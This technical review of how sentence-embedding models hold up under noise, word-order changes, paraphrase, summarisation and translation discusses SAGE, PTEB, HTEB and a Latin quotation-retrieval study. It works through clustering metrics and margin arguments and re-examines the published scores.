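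When Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 examples of each kind to SBERT's training data, its correlation on relational changes rose from 0.25 to 0.60, while its score on ordinary STS pairs fell from 86.7 to 84.4. ChatGPT generated both the new training examples and the test, so some of the gain may come from SBERT learning ChatGPT's style. Still, the insensitivity seems to come largely from the training data rather than a limit on what a single vector can hold.

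*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled test. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph by a fixed rule and generates a new sentence from it. The rules include swapping roles, adding a negation, replacing a word with its opposite or a more general term, and removing a detail. A filter keeps only the sentences that a separate model classifies, with over 90% confidence, as contradicting the original. Two people checked 200 pairs and found that the meaning had changed in 98–100% of them.

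The test then checks whether an embedding model places a true paraphrase closer to the original than it places the altered sentence. In one of the two source datasets, paraphrases share few words with their originals (an average word overlap of 0.4), so a model that relies on matching words gets the wrong answer. Unlike SAGE's shuffling, this method changes one aspect of meaning at a time and produces readable sentences.

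Recent studies suggest that larger models represent word order better than the 2023 results imply. *ReverseEOL* (2026) used the language model LLaMA-2-7B to embed texts in normal, reversed and shuffled order. It compared the sets of vectors with CKA, a measure that is 1 when two sets have the same pattern of similarities. Changing only the prompt gave values above 0.90, while reversing or shuffling the text gave 0.67 to 0.71. Word order clearly affected these embeddings, but the result does not show that the model distinguished a swap of roles from a harmless reordering, since unnatural text could change the vectors for other reasons.

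*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) comes closer to testing roles. It trained a simple model to reconstruct sentence embeddings from a list of words and their roles: subject, verb or object. During training, some nouns never appeared as subjects and others never appeared as objects. On sentences that used these nouns in the missing roles, the reconstruction still explained about 94% of the variance in embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 96% in those from ModernBERT. This is good evidence that the embeddings combine words and roles in a regular way, but weaker evidence that roles have a large effect on cosine similarity, because the choice of words probably accounts for most of the variance.

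*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), however, found that shuffling the words barely changed which internal units were active, or how often, in two small text-generating models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. This finding is compatible with the order effects in LLaMA-2-7B because the study's statistics cover many texts together. The same units can be active equally often across a collection while the vector of each sentence changes.

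## Why a model can cluster well and still fail under noise

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small had the best clustering score in SAGE, 0.483, and the worst robustness score, 0.011. The two scores depend on different similarities. To cluster well, a model has to place texts closer to others on the same topic than to texts on other topics. The robustness score depends on whether the model places a noisy copy of a document closer to the original than it places the document's summary. A model can separate topics well and still place the summary closer. The scores can therefore diverge without a trade-off, although Goel and colleagues treat this result as an extreme case of one.

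### What the clustering score measures

V-measure compares computed clusters with known categories. It combines homogeneity, which is highest when each cluster contains texts from only one category, with completeness, which is highest when each category's texts all fall in one cluster. With C for the categories and K for the clusters,

$$h=1-\frac{H(C\mid K)}{H(C)},\qquad c=1-\frac{H(K\mid C)}{H(K)},\qquad V=\frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

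H(C) is the entropy of the categories, which measures how uncertain a randomly chosen text's category is. H(C|K) is the uncertainty that remains once the text's cluster is known. V is the harmonic mean of homogeneity h and completeness c. Goel and colleagues swap the labels C and K in their appendix, which exchanges h and c but leaves V the same.

Suppose a collection has four texts about horses and four about interest rates:

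| Clusters | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per topic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One per topic, but with one interest-rate text among the horses | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Eight clusters of one text each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two clusters, each with two texts on each topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One misplaced text out of eight lowers V to 0.56, so a score near 0.5 can go with clusters that are mostly right.

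SAGE uses agglomerative clustering, which starts with every text in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until it reaches the true number of categories. It defines the distance between two clusters as the largest distance between a text in one and a text in the other, a rule called complete linkage. MTEB uses k-means, so SAGE's clustering scores are not comparable with those on MTEB's leaderboard.

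SAGE's clustering test uses unaltered texts from MTEB's 11 clustering datasets: titles and abstracts of research preprints, titles and posts from Stack Exchange and Reddit, and subject lines of newsgroup posts. Some contain natural mistakes, but if the Reddit texts resemble the collection that Peters and Martins cite, only about one word in fifty is misspelled. The robustness test uses different documents and damages half or more of their words. The clustering test therefore included nothing like the text on which text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011.

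### A noisy copy that stays in its topic

An invented example with vectors of four numbers shows how a model can cluster well and still fail under noise. The first number stands for content about horses, the second for content about interest rates, the third for the effect of noise, and the fourth for the difference between a summary and a full document.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the original |
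|---|---|---|
| Original document about horses | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Its summary | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Its noisy copy | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 |
| Centre of the interest-rate topic | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |

Suppose the original is also the centre of the horse topic. The noisy copy has a similarity of 0.6 with that centre and 0 with the centre of the interest-rate topic, so it is still assigned to the horse topic. It would be even if heavier noise reduced the 0.6 to 0.1. But the model fails SAGE's ordering test, because the summary has a similarity of 0.8 with the original, which is higher than the noisy copy's 0.6.

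If every document in a collection behaved this way, assigning each noisy copy to the nearest topic centre would produce no mistakes, but the share of documents whose noisy copies all scored higher than the summary would be zero. For text-embedding-3-small, that share was at most about 3%.

### When texts cluster by noise instead of topic

A noisy text about interest rates might have the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). Its similarity to the noisy text about horses is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The noisy horse text is therefore closer to a text on an unrelated subject than to its original, because the noise changed both vectors in the same way.

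This does no harm if the whole collection is noisy. In the example, noisy texts on the same topic have a similarity of 1, and noisy texts on different topics have a similarity of 0.64, up from 0 for clean texts. Like the shared direction discussed under normalised drift, the noise shrinks every cosine distance to 36% of its original size and leaves the order of the distances unchanged. Complete linkage depends only on that order, so it produces the same clusters as before.

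A mixture of clean and noisy texts is harder to cluster. Suppose there is one clean and one noisy text on each topic, and the algorithm must form two clusters. Complete linkage first merges the two noisy texts, because their similarity of 0.64 is the highest among the four texts. The next merge is a tie, because every remaining option would group two texts with a similarity of 0. Real texts on different topics usually have a little in common. If the two clean texts had a similarity of 0.1, each would have a similarity of only 0.06 to the noisy text on the other topic, so the algorithm would merge the clean texts next. The result would be one noisy cluster and one clean cluster, with a V-measure of 0 against the topics.

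K-means is less easily misled in this case. It is designed to minimise the total squared distance between texts and their cluster centres. For the four original vectors, that total is 0.8 when the clusters follow the topics and 1.36 when they follow the noise. Clustering by topic is therefore the better solution, but k-means can still get stuck on the noise-based clusters if it starts there, because every text is already nearest to its own cluster's centre. A collection that clusters poorly under SAGE's procedure may still cluster well under MTEB's.

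The example also assumes that noise moves every text in the same direction. If the noisy text about interest rates had moved in a direction of its own, its similarity to the noisy text about horses would be 0, and complete linkage would recover the topics even from the mixture. A systematic change, such as replacing vowels with digits, adds the same unusual characters to every text, so it probably moves texts in a common direction more than scattered typos do.

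### The condition in terms of margins

Write x for the original, x′ for its noisy copy and z for its summary. Let a be the centre of the text's own topic and b any other topic's centre. SAGE's ordering test requires a positive value of

$$\cos(x',x)-\cos(z,x)$$

while assignment to the right topic requires a positive value of

$$\cos(x',a)-\max_b\cos(x',b)$$

In the example, the ordering margin is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the topic margin is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Neither margin determines the other, because only the ordering margin depends on the summary and only the topic margin depends on the other topics.

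When a program has to find the clusters itself, similarities between all pairs of texts matter. Define

$$M=\min_{\text{same topic}}\cos(u,v)-\max_{\text{different topics}}\cos(u,v)$$

If M is positive, every pair of texts on the same topic is closer together than any pair on different topics, and complete linkage, given the number of topics, recovers them exactly.

| Collection in the example | Lowest similarity within a topic | Highest similarity between topics | M |
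|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All noisy | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Clean and noisy mixed | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 |

Clusters are guaranteed to survive if the drift is small enough. If noise moves each vector by at most a distance R, the similarity between two texts changes by at most 2R, because both texts can move. The margin M is the difference between two similarities, so it shrinks by at most 4R, and a clean collection with M greater than 4R keeps a positive margin whatever the direction of the drift. This condition is much stricter than necessary. In the example, R is 0.89, so M would have to exceed 3.6, which is impossible because two cosines differ by at most 2. The topics still survive intact when all the texts are noisy, because survival depends on the direction of the drift as much as on its size.

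### Clustering paraphrased and translated text

This explanation predicts that altering a whole collection in one way should do limited damage to its clusters. PTEB provides a test, because a single language model paraphrased all the texts. Frank and Afli clustered the subject lines of posts from 20 newsgroups before and after paraphrasing, and averaged the results of six runs (V-measure × 100):

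| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 55.5 | 50.0 | −5.5 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 51.3 | 48.5 | −2.7 |
| all-mpnet-base | 50.2 | 47.4 | −2.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 45.6 | 39.6 | −6.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 33.0 | 34.5 | +1.5 |

On paraphrased text, the models lost 3.1 points on average, about 7% of their scores. Their ranking did not change, even though the best model had one of the largest losses. EmbeddingGemma's gain is about three times the variation between runs, so it is probably real. The model started from a much lower score, and the paraphrases came from another model in Google's Gemma family, whose style may suit it.

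On MasakhaNEWS, a collection of news in English, French and African languages, the changes for four models ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.7. Three of the four changes were smaller than the variation between runs.

HTEB applies stronger changes, including summaries, expansions and translations. Frank and Afli tested 11 models on three English clustering datasets: titles of biology preprints, titles of medical preprints, and newsgroup subject lines. The averages and losses below are calculated from their published scores. The altered score weights changes of wording, length and language equally.

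| Model | Original | Altered | Loss in points | Loss in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 52.9 | 43.1 | 9.8 | 19% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 9.2 | 19% |
| Stella-EN-400M | 43.3 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 19% |
| Jina-v5-small | 42.4 | 39.3 | 3.0 | 7% |
| Jasper-600M | 42.1 | 33.6 | 8.5 | 20% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 42.0 | 33.8 | 8.2 | 19% |
| mxbai-embed-large | 38.9 | 30.8 | 8.0 | 21% |
| all-mpnet-base | 37.8 | 29.6 | 8.2 | 22% |
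| E5-Mistral | 36.1 | 27.5 | 8.7 | 24% |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 7.0 | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 32.6 | 30.2 | 2.4 | 7% |

Models that cluster clean text better also tend to cluster altered text better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two scores. They tend to lose more points when the text is altered (rank correlation 0.62), but a smaller percentage of their score (−0.37). Most models lost about a fifth of their score, so those with higher clean scores generally lost more points. The correlation in points is also partly an artifact, because loss is the clean score minus the altered one, and any luck that raises a model's clean score also raises its loss.

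A model may also lose many points because it trained on the benchmark's own texts and does worse once the wording changes. F2LLM-v2-4B could be an example, since it scored far above the others on the biology titles (56.0) and then lost 14.7 points there. Across all of HTEB's English tasks, however, losses were slightly smaller where the model was known to have trained on the dataset (8.4 points) than where it was not (8.8).

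HTEB also comes close to comparing a uniform change with a mixed one. One transformation translates every text into the same language, and another translates each text into a randomly chosen language. Across three models and all 19 English datasets, scores fell by an average of 11.3 points with the single language and 16.5 with random languages. The larger drop is consistent with texts partly clustering by language when the languages are mixed. The evidence is weak because most of these datasets test something other than clustering. When a task compares two sentences, for instance, random translation usually puts them in different languages, which makes the task harder for a reason unrelated to clustering.

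These transformations all replace one fluent text with another, without adding character noise. The results therefore support the margin explanation, but they don't show how well any of the models would cluster scanned pages.

### Recognising and locating quotations in damaged Latin

*From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis* (de la Selle, 2026) provides evidence on character errors from a task that partly resembles clustering. It tested how well embeddings find biblical quotations and allusions in early Christian writers. The main test used 37,227 verses of the Latin Bible and 4,410 sentences from Augustine's *De Trinitate*, 1,189 of which experts had marked as reusing the Bible.

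The study tests detection and retrieval separately. Detection means deciding whether a sentence reuses the Bible at all. Each sentence's score is its highest similarity to any verse, and the measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sentence with a reuse scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Retrieval means finding which verse the sentence reuses, and the measure is how often a correct verse ranks first. Detection is coarse, like sorting by topic, because a sentence can score high by being close to the wrong verse. Retrieval requires a precise match, somewhat like identifying the original of a noisy copy.

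To simulate errors in the automatic reading of manuscripts, de la Selle substituted, inserted and deleted characters in Augustine's sentences. In the table below, LaBerta is a Latin language model. CSE is LaBerta with contrastive training on *De Trinitate*, and TSDAE is LaBerta trained to rebuild sentences after random deletions. SPhilBerta and multilingual-e5 are multilingual sentence-embedding models.

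| Model | AUC, clean → errors | Correct verse first, clean → errors | AUC above chance left | Correct-verse rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBerta with TSDAE | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.12 | 50% | 30% |
| LaBerta with CSE | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.61 → 0.20 | 35% | 33% |
| LaBerta | 0.82 → 0.62 | 0.42 → 0.11 | 38% | 26% |
| SPhilBerta, tuned on Latin parallels | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.43 → 0.15 | 45% | 35% |
| SPhilBerta | 0.77 → 0.61 | 0.39 → 0.11 | 41% | 28% |
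| multilingual-e5, tuned on Latin parallels | 0.76 → 0.56 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 23% | 35% |

Under noise, LaBerta with CSE lost nearly the same share of its performance in detection as in retrieval, once the scores are adjusted for guessing. De la Selle concludes that retrieval suffers far more, and the raw scores give that impression, since the model kept 72% of its AUC but only 33% of its correct-verse rate. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while it almost never finds the right verse out of 37,227. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, therefore count only the part of AUC above 0.5.

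Detection still held up better in five of the six models, keeping 39% on average against 31% for retrieval. With simulated scribal abbreviations, a milder change, the averages were 90% and 79%. Coarse decisions therefore survived character noise better than precise ones, but the gap was much smaller than in the raw scores. The errors were synthetic and left out problems such as scrambled reading order, so results on real transcriptions could differ.

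The study also supports the use of margins, at least on clean text. For each of eight models, de la Selle measured, in standard deviations, how much closer sentences were to the verses they reuse (true pairs) than random pairs were to each other. The models ranked in almost the same order by this margin as by retrieval (rank correlation 0.90). Contrastive training moved the true pairs farther apart, but it moved random pairs apart much more, so LaBerta's margin rose from 3.1 to 6.0. TSDAE training brought the true pairs closer together but hardly changed the margin (3.2), and the resulting model found the correct verse slightly less often than plain LaBerta.

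### Does better clustering cost robustness?

The claim of a trade-off rests on these scores from Goel and colleagues:

| System | Clustering | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.483 | 0.011 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.443 | 0.243 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.397 | 0.229 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.396 | 0.070 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.387 | 0.319 |
| BM25 | 0.209 | 0.283 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.191 | 0.163 |
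| ROUGE | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.140 | 0.333 |

Across the five embedding models, the rank correlation between clustering and robustness is −0.6. With only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 35% of the time. The negative sign depends entirely on text-embedding-3-small and gemini-embedding-001, each of which ranks first on one measure and last on the other. The other three models rank in the same order on both.

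The Levenshtein ratio has the worst clustering score and the best robustness score, the opposite of text-embedding-3-small. It compares only characters, so it rates a damaged copy of a text as similar to the original but doesn't measure whether two texts share a topic. Clustering ability and robustness are still compatible, since gemini-embedding-001 beats BM25, Jaccard similarity and ROUGE on both scores.

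Good clustering could lower SAGE's robustness score without making a model more sensitive to noise. Suppose that a share a of each vector's squared length depends only on the topic and the rest on the details of the text. If two texts on the same topic have details with a cosine similarity of g, then their overall similarity is

$$a+(1-a)g$$

Let a document and its summary have g = 0.2, and let a noisy copy of the document have a similarity of 0.8 with the original. With a = 0.5, the summary's similarity to the document is 0.6, below the noisy copy's 0.8, so the model passes the ordering test. With a = 0.9, texts on the same topic lie much closer together, which helps clustering, but the summary's similarity rises to 0.92 and the model fails the test. The noise moves the copy equally far in both cases. Text-embedding-3-small may be like the second model, but the published scores are not enough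 to tell.

Other evidence counts against a general trade-off. In the PTEB and HTEB results, the models with the best clustering scores on clean text usually had the best scores on altered text too. On HTEB's two multilingual clustering datasets, the scores of the two best models on the original text, Jina-v5-small and F2LLM-v2-4B, changed by about a point or less when the text was altered. In the Latin study, the top three models at finding the correct verse in clean sentences kept their ranks after simulated errors were added. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, contrastive training on sentence pairs made models less sensitive to typos.

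SAGE's result is therefore a poor reason to avoid using text-embedding-3-small to sort clean text by topic. But the model's clustering score doesn't show how well it would sort a mixture of clean and badly scanned pages. To test whether the model clusters such a mixture by noise, an operator can label a sample of the texts as clean or damaged, then compute the V-measure of the clusters against both these labels and the topics. If damage is spread evenly across the topics, the V-measure for the damage labels should be close to zero, and a high value means that the model is grouping pages by scan quality.

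## Paraphrase, length and language changes

When a language model rewrites a text, it replaces valid words with other valid words. An embedding model has well-trained starting vectors for all of these words, but not for the fragments of a typo such as "trsut". Rewritten text is difficult because the embedding model has to produce nearly the same embedding from different words.

Unlike most typos, rewritten sentences also need to be checked for changes in meaning. A rewriter might drop a "mostly" or turn "may" into "will", and a reader can't detect this without the original sentence, though they can recover the original word from a typo like "hrose". If scores fall after rewriting, either the embedding model handled the new wording poorly or the meaning changed. Frank and Afli built PTEB and HTEB to measure failures of the embedding model, so the results depend on how well they checked the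 rewritten texts.

### Choosing a judge and a paraphraser

For PTEB, Frank and Afli needed one language model to write paraphrases and another to judge whether they kept the meaning. They considered three open models small enough for consumer hardware: Google's Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

They first chose the judge by having each candidate rate the sentence pairs in nine English STS datasets. Gemma's ratings had the highest average correlation with the human ratings, 83.2 out of 100, against 80.9 for Qwen and 80.0 for gpt-oss. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma did almost as well (82.8), but a 1-billion-parameter version scored only 33.3. All three candidates were less reliable on long texts, with an average correlation above 80 for sentences of fewer than ten words and 64 for texts of twenty words or more.

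Gemma then rated paraphrases from all three models from 0 to 5. Frank and Afli also measured how many words each paraphraser inserted, deleted or replaced, as a share of the longer sentence's length.

| Paraphraser | Rated similarity to the original | Share of words edited | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.26 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.39 | 0.63 | 5.35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.44 | 0.55 | 1.24 |

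They chose Gemma again because it edited the most words and ran fastest, although its paraphrases had the lowest similarity rating. The extra edits make the test harder for embedding models, but they also give Gemma more chances to alter the meaning.

Because Gemma had rated its own paraphrases, Frank and Afli had three other language models rate the same ones. Their average ratings ranged from 4.22 to 4.68. Human raters gave 400 paraphrases in eight languages other than English an average of 4.05. Arabic had the highest average, at 4.43, and Hausa the lowest, at 3.34. In Hausa, 13% of the paraphrases received a 0, and only 70% reached the acceptable level of 3. French did worse than expected for such a widely used language, with 84% rated 3 or above. PTEB includes no human ratings of English paraphrases, but HTEB later added them.

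### What paraphrasing costs

Frank and Afli paraphrased each dataset six times, embedded the originals and the paraphrases with the same software, and scored both with MTEB's usual measures. The table shows the average change for five embedding models on English text.

| Task | Data | Mean change (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Questions from bank customers | −5.8 | −6.3 to −4.7 |
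| STS | Nine datasets | −3.9 | −5.1 to −1.7 |
| Judging summaries | News summaries | −3.6 | −5.9 to −2.0 |
| Clustering | Newsgroup subject lines | −3.1 | −6.0 to +1.5 |
| Retrieval | Counterarguments | −1.3 | −3.8 to +3.4 |
| Reranking | Questions about Ubuntu software | −1.2 | −2.6 to +0.3 |
| Pair classification | Pairs of tweets | −0.2 | −4.9 to +4.9 |

The average change across tasks is −2.72. For pair classification, the published table gives −0.64, but the five changes beside it average −0.24, and only −0.24 is consistent with the overall average.

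Frank and Afli suggest that classification suffers most because it relies on keywords that paraphrasing removes. But the English result comes from one dataset, Banking77, whose customer questions fall into 77 closely related categories. On HTEB, which has three English classification datasets, the 11 models tested lost an average of 10.5 points on Banking77 but only 3.0 on product reviews sorted into two categories. Those losses include the effect of translation, so their size can't be compared with PTEB's, but they suggest that the number and closeness of the categories matter more than whether the task is classification.

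Outside English, PTEB covers six datasets in 25 languages. Four embedding models lost 1.21 points on average on these, with the largest losses again in classification (3.2) and STS (2.7). Frank and Afli take the larger English losses as a sign that models may have adapted to the wording of MTEB's English texts. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the datasets and some of the models differ between the two tests.

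Average scores rose on two of PTEB's 20 datasets, STS22 and RuBQ. STS22 contains news articles averaging 461 words, far longer than the texts in the other STS datasets. Frank and Afli suggest that each changed word matters less in a long text. But the average gain of 0.5 points came mainly from EmbeddingGemma, which gained 5.2, while the other four models lost 0.6 on average. On RuBQ, a Russian reranking dataset, all four models tested improved, though two of them by less than the variation between runs.

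EmbeddingGemma's scores rose on four of the seven English tasks and fell by only 0.15 points on average, but its original scores were the lowest on all seven.

### Eight ways of rewriting

For HTEB, Frank and Afli extended the method to eight transformations, which change a text's wording and style, length, or language. They first tested 16 language models for mechanical errors, such as returning the text unchanged or answering in the wrong language. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest error rate, 3.0%, and the highest average rating when the best five models rated one another's output.

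The examples below start from the sentence "A man is singing and playing a guitar." For each transformation, three people rated each of 100 texts for quality and fluency, for a total of 4,800 ratings. The last column shows the average change in score for three embedding models on English data.

| Transformation | Example | Quality rating (1–5) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Someone is performing music by both vocalizing and strumming a guitar." | 4.07 | −4.0 |
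| Back-translation | "A man sings and plays guitar." | 4.10 | −3.0 |
| Change of style | "An individual is vocalizing musical notes accompanied by strumming a six-string instrument." | 3.95 | −5.9 |
| Expansion | A paragraph of added detail about his voice, his audience and his surroundings | 4.36 | −3.9 |
| Summary | "Man sings with guitar." | 3.87 | −6.4 |
| Expansion, then summary | "A musician sings and plays guitar, sharing stories through sound in a peaceful moment." | 3.83 | −6.2 |
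| Translation into one language | "Ein Mann singt und spielt Gitarre." | 4.28 | −11.3 |
| Translation into random languages | The same, with a language drawn for each text | 4.28 | −16.5 |

Expansion has the highest quality rating even though it invents details. Frank and Afli asked raters whether the original core meaning survived, and it usually does when a text only gains material. An expansion fails the stricter standard that both versions say the same thing. The "peaceful moment" in the sentence that was expanded and then summarised also has no basis in the original.

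The English tests covered 11 embedding models on 19 datasets, and the multilingual tests covered nine models on 13 datasets. Four models were in both, for a total of 16 models and 32 datasets. In search and reranking tasks, the tests changed only the queries. Each overall score weights the three axes equally.

| | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Average original score | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Change from wording and style | −4.07 | −2.42 |
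| Change from length | −5.04 | −2.92 |
| Change from language | −16.12 | −0.79 |
| Overall change | −8.41 | −2.04 |
| Overall change without the Language axis | −4.56 | −2.67 |

The English average is so low mainly because several of the models were built for English only. Four of them lost 26 to 31 points on the Language axis, while the multilingual models Jina-v5-small, F2LLM-v2-4B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 5 to 6. Frank and Afli advise anyone who handles only English text to leave this axis out. Without it, the gap between English and multilingual data shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.9.

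Translation did little harm in the multilingual tests, and one older model, Paraphrase-Multilingual-MPNet, gained 3.2 points. The likely reason is that the texts were translated into Spanish, French, German, Turkish and Arabic. The embedding model may handle a news story better in German than in the original isiZulu, for example.

Some of the gap between English and the other languages remains under fairer comparisons. With the Language axis excluded, the four models included in both tests lost 4.4 points on English data and 2.3 on multilingual data. Frank and Afli also translated one English STS dataset into German and repeated all eight transformations on it. The multilingual models lost 7.7 points on the English version and 6.1 on the German one. This could be because the models have adapted to English benchmark texts, or because Gemma rewrites some languages better than others.

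### A typical change when datasets differ widely

A few datasets with very large losses can dominate an ordinary average. Frank and Afli therefore also report the Hodges–Lehmann shift, which limits the influence of such outliers. For the score changes d₁ to dₙ on n datasets, it is

$$\hat\Delta=\operatorname{median}\left\{\frac{d_i+d_j}{2}:1\le i\le j\le n\right\}$$

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the median of the averages of all pairs of changes, including each change paired with itself. If a transformation lowers scores on four datasets by 1, 2, 3 and 20 points, the mean loss is 6.5, which is far from every individual loss. The ten pair averages are 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 10.5, 11, 11.5 and 20, so the Hodges–Lehmann loss is 2.75. This describes the typical dataset well but doesn't reflect the 20-point loss, which a user with similar data would want to know about.

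On English data, the shift was negative and statistically significant for all eight transformations. On multilingual data, only three of the eight shifts were significant. For the other five, gains on some datasets cancelled losses on others, but the median change, ignoring direction, was still 1.2 to 3.6 points.

Frank and Afli average the three runs of each dataset before testing, because repeated rewrites of the same texts are not independent evidence. In one of PTEB's main comparisons between embedding models, they had counted six runs on nine datasets as 54 separate results, which makes differences look more certain than they are. They added a stricter version of this comparison in an appendix.

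Even in HTEB, the runs probably vary less than a user's own rewrites would. Frank and Afli set Gemma's temperature to zero, so it always chooses the most probable next token. Repeated runs therefore differ mainly in which languages the software picks at random, which partly explains why model rankings agreed so well from run to run.

### Which rankings change?

Kendall's tau averaged 0.761 on HTEB's multilingual datasets and 0.555 on its English ones. On the multilingual datasets, 12% of model pairs changed order, about half the share on the English ones. On the English datasets, tau was 0.742 for changes of wording and style, 0.619 for changes of length and 0.373 for changes of language.

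These are averages of rankings on single datasets, where models are often close together. The ranking by average score is far more stable. Without the Language axis, the published English scores put the 11 models in the same order before and after transformation, except that the fifth and sixth swap places. NV-Embed-v2 stays first. Its fall to fourth in the overall ranking comes entirely from translation, so it is not a reason to avoid the model for English text.

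### Does a lower score mean a brittle model?

A drop in score is evidence of brittleness only if the original label still fits the rewritten text. Frank and Afli compared three paraphrasers on one STS dataset and found that Gemma, which made the largest edits, caused the largest drops for four of five embedding models. They conclude that a good test needs large edits. But the larger the share of words a paraphraser changed, the lower the rated similarity between its paraphrases and the originals. The larger drops could therefore come from different wording, lost meaning, or both.

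The wording of the paraphrase request hardly matters. Four versions gave average STS scores between 74.2 and 75.2 for one model. The choice of rewriting model matters more. When Frank and Afli replaced Gemma with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the overall drop for three embedding models changed only from 7.9 to 6.8 points, but the drop from summaries shrank from 6.4 to 1.3. Gemma's summaries kept 37% of the original words and Qwen's kept 63%, so a result for "summarisation" depends heavily on how short the summaries are.

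Frank and Afli respond to the objection that poor rewriting causes the drops by pointing to the weak link between rated quality and drift. If bad rewrites were responsible, the texts with low ratings should have drifted much farther than the others, and mostly they did not. This is only a partial answer, because it covers drift in one embedding model, while the drops are in task scores. The ratings also apply to each text alone, whereas an STS label describes the relation between two texts. A rewriter could rewrite two sentences acceptably and still make them less alike, for example by calling a guitar player a "musician" in one and a "man" in the other.

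A small additional study tested this directly by having people rate the similarity of 50 sentence pairs from an STS dataset, before and after paraphrasing, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating fell only slightly, from 2.36 to 2.28, and the ratings of 88% of the pairs changed by no more than one point. Results were similar for translation and for expansion followed by summarisation.

An unchanged average does not protect an STS score, however, because that score depends on the order of the pairs. The ratings of individual pairs differed by 0.65 points on average after paraphrasing. For normally distributed differences, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.81. If the original ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 5, their standard deviation would be 1.44, and random changes of that size would leave the following correlation between old and new ratings:

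$$\frac{1.44}{\sqrt{1.44^2+0.81^2}}\approx 0.87$$

Even a model that reproduced the original ratings perfectly would then lose about 13 points. Much of the difference probably comes from inconsistent rating, since the new raters differed even more (by 0.79) from the dataset's official ratings of the unchanged pairs. But even if only a quarter of the variance came from real changes in meaning, the perfect model would still lose about 4 points, close to the average loss of 4.5 points for PTEB's five models on the same dataset. Changed labels could therefore explain a large part of the drop in STS scores, and ruling this out would require people to rate the same unchanged pairs twice.

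This problem is smaller for tasks with coarse labels. A question about a lost bank card usually keeps the same label when paraphrased, so the drops in performance on Banking77 are better evidence of brittleness than those on STS.

Embedding models trained on machine-written text may appear more robust than they are because the rewrites resemble their training text in style. Frank and Afli acknowledge this possibility but did not test for it. E5-Mistral, which was trained partly on text written by a language model, fits this concern on only one task. In PTEB, it lost only 2.7 points on STS, about half as much as most of its competitors, but it lost more than any other model on clustering. Paraphrases written by people would provide a better test than comparing models that differ in many other ways.

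### Are larger or better models more robust?

Frank and Afli compared 14 models from three families, ranging from 80 million to 27 billion parameters, on HTEB's English datasets. Larger models scored higher on both original and transformed text, but the gap between the two scores stayed near five points in most cases. Size helped mainly with translated text. PTEB gives a similar result for STS:

| Qwen3-Embedding model | Original | Paraphrased | Loss |
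|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 81.4 | 77.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 billion | 84.3 | 78.7 | 5.5 |
| 8 billion | 84.9 | 79.9 | 5.0 |

On either kind of text, the smallest model scores about three points below the largest.

Frank and Afli conclude from results like these that scores on unaltered text cannot replace tests of robustness. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue nearly the opposite about models that generate text, which they say become robust on a task once they master it. They tested nine models on six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. Each model answered 100 questions per dataset under 24 conditions, including paraphrased questions, added random characters and different worked examples. A question counted as robust only if all 24 answers agreed.

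Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure. On film reviews, where accuracy was 95–97%, the models gave 24 matching answers for 81–94% of the texts. High accuracy alone would not guarantee this, because a model with 96% accuracy that made errors at random would get all 24 versions right only about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring robustness separately.

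The two claims rest on different comparisons. Most of the variation in the generative study comes from task difficulty, with accuracy and consistency both high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, whereas HTEB compares models on the same tasks. Models in the generative study also differ when the task is held constant. On a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had accuracies one point apart, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

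Among HTEB's English models, those that score higher on clean text also tend to lose more when the text is changed. Leaving out the Language axis, the rank correlation between a model's original score and the points it lost is 0.91. The correlation is still 0.87 when the loss is measured as a percentage of the original score, although nearly all the models lost between 6% and 7.5%. Clean scores are therefore an excellent guide to which model will score highest on reworded English text, but a high clean score doesn't mean a model will lose less.

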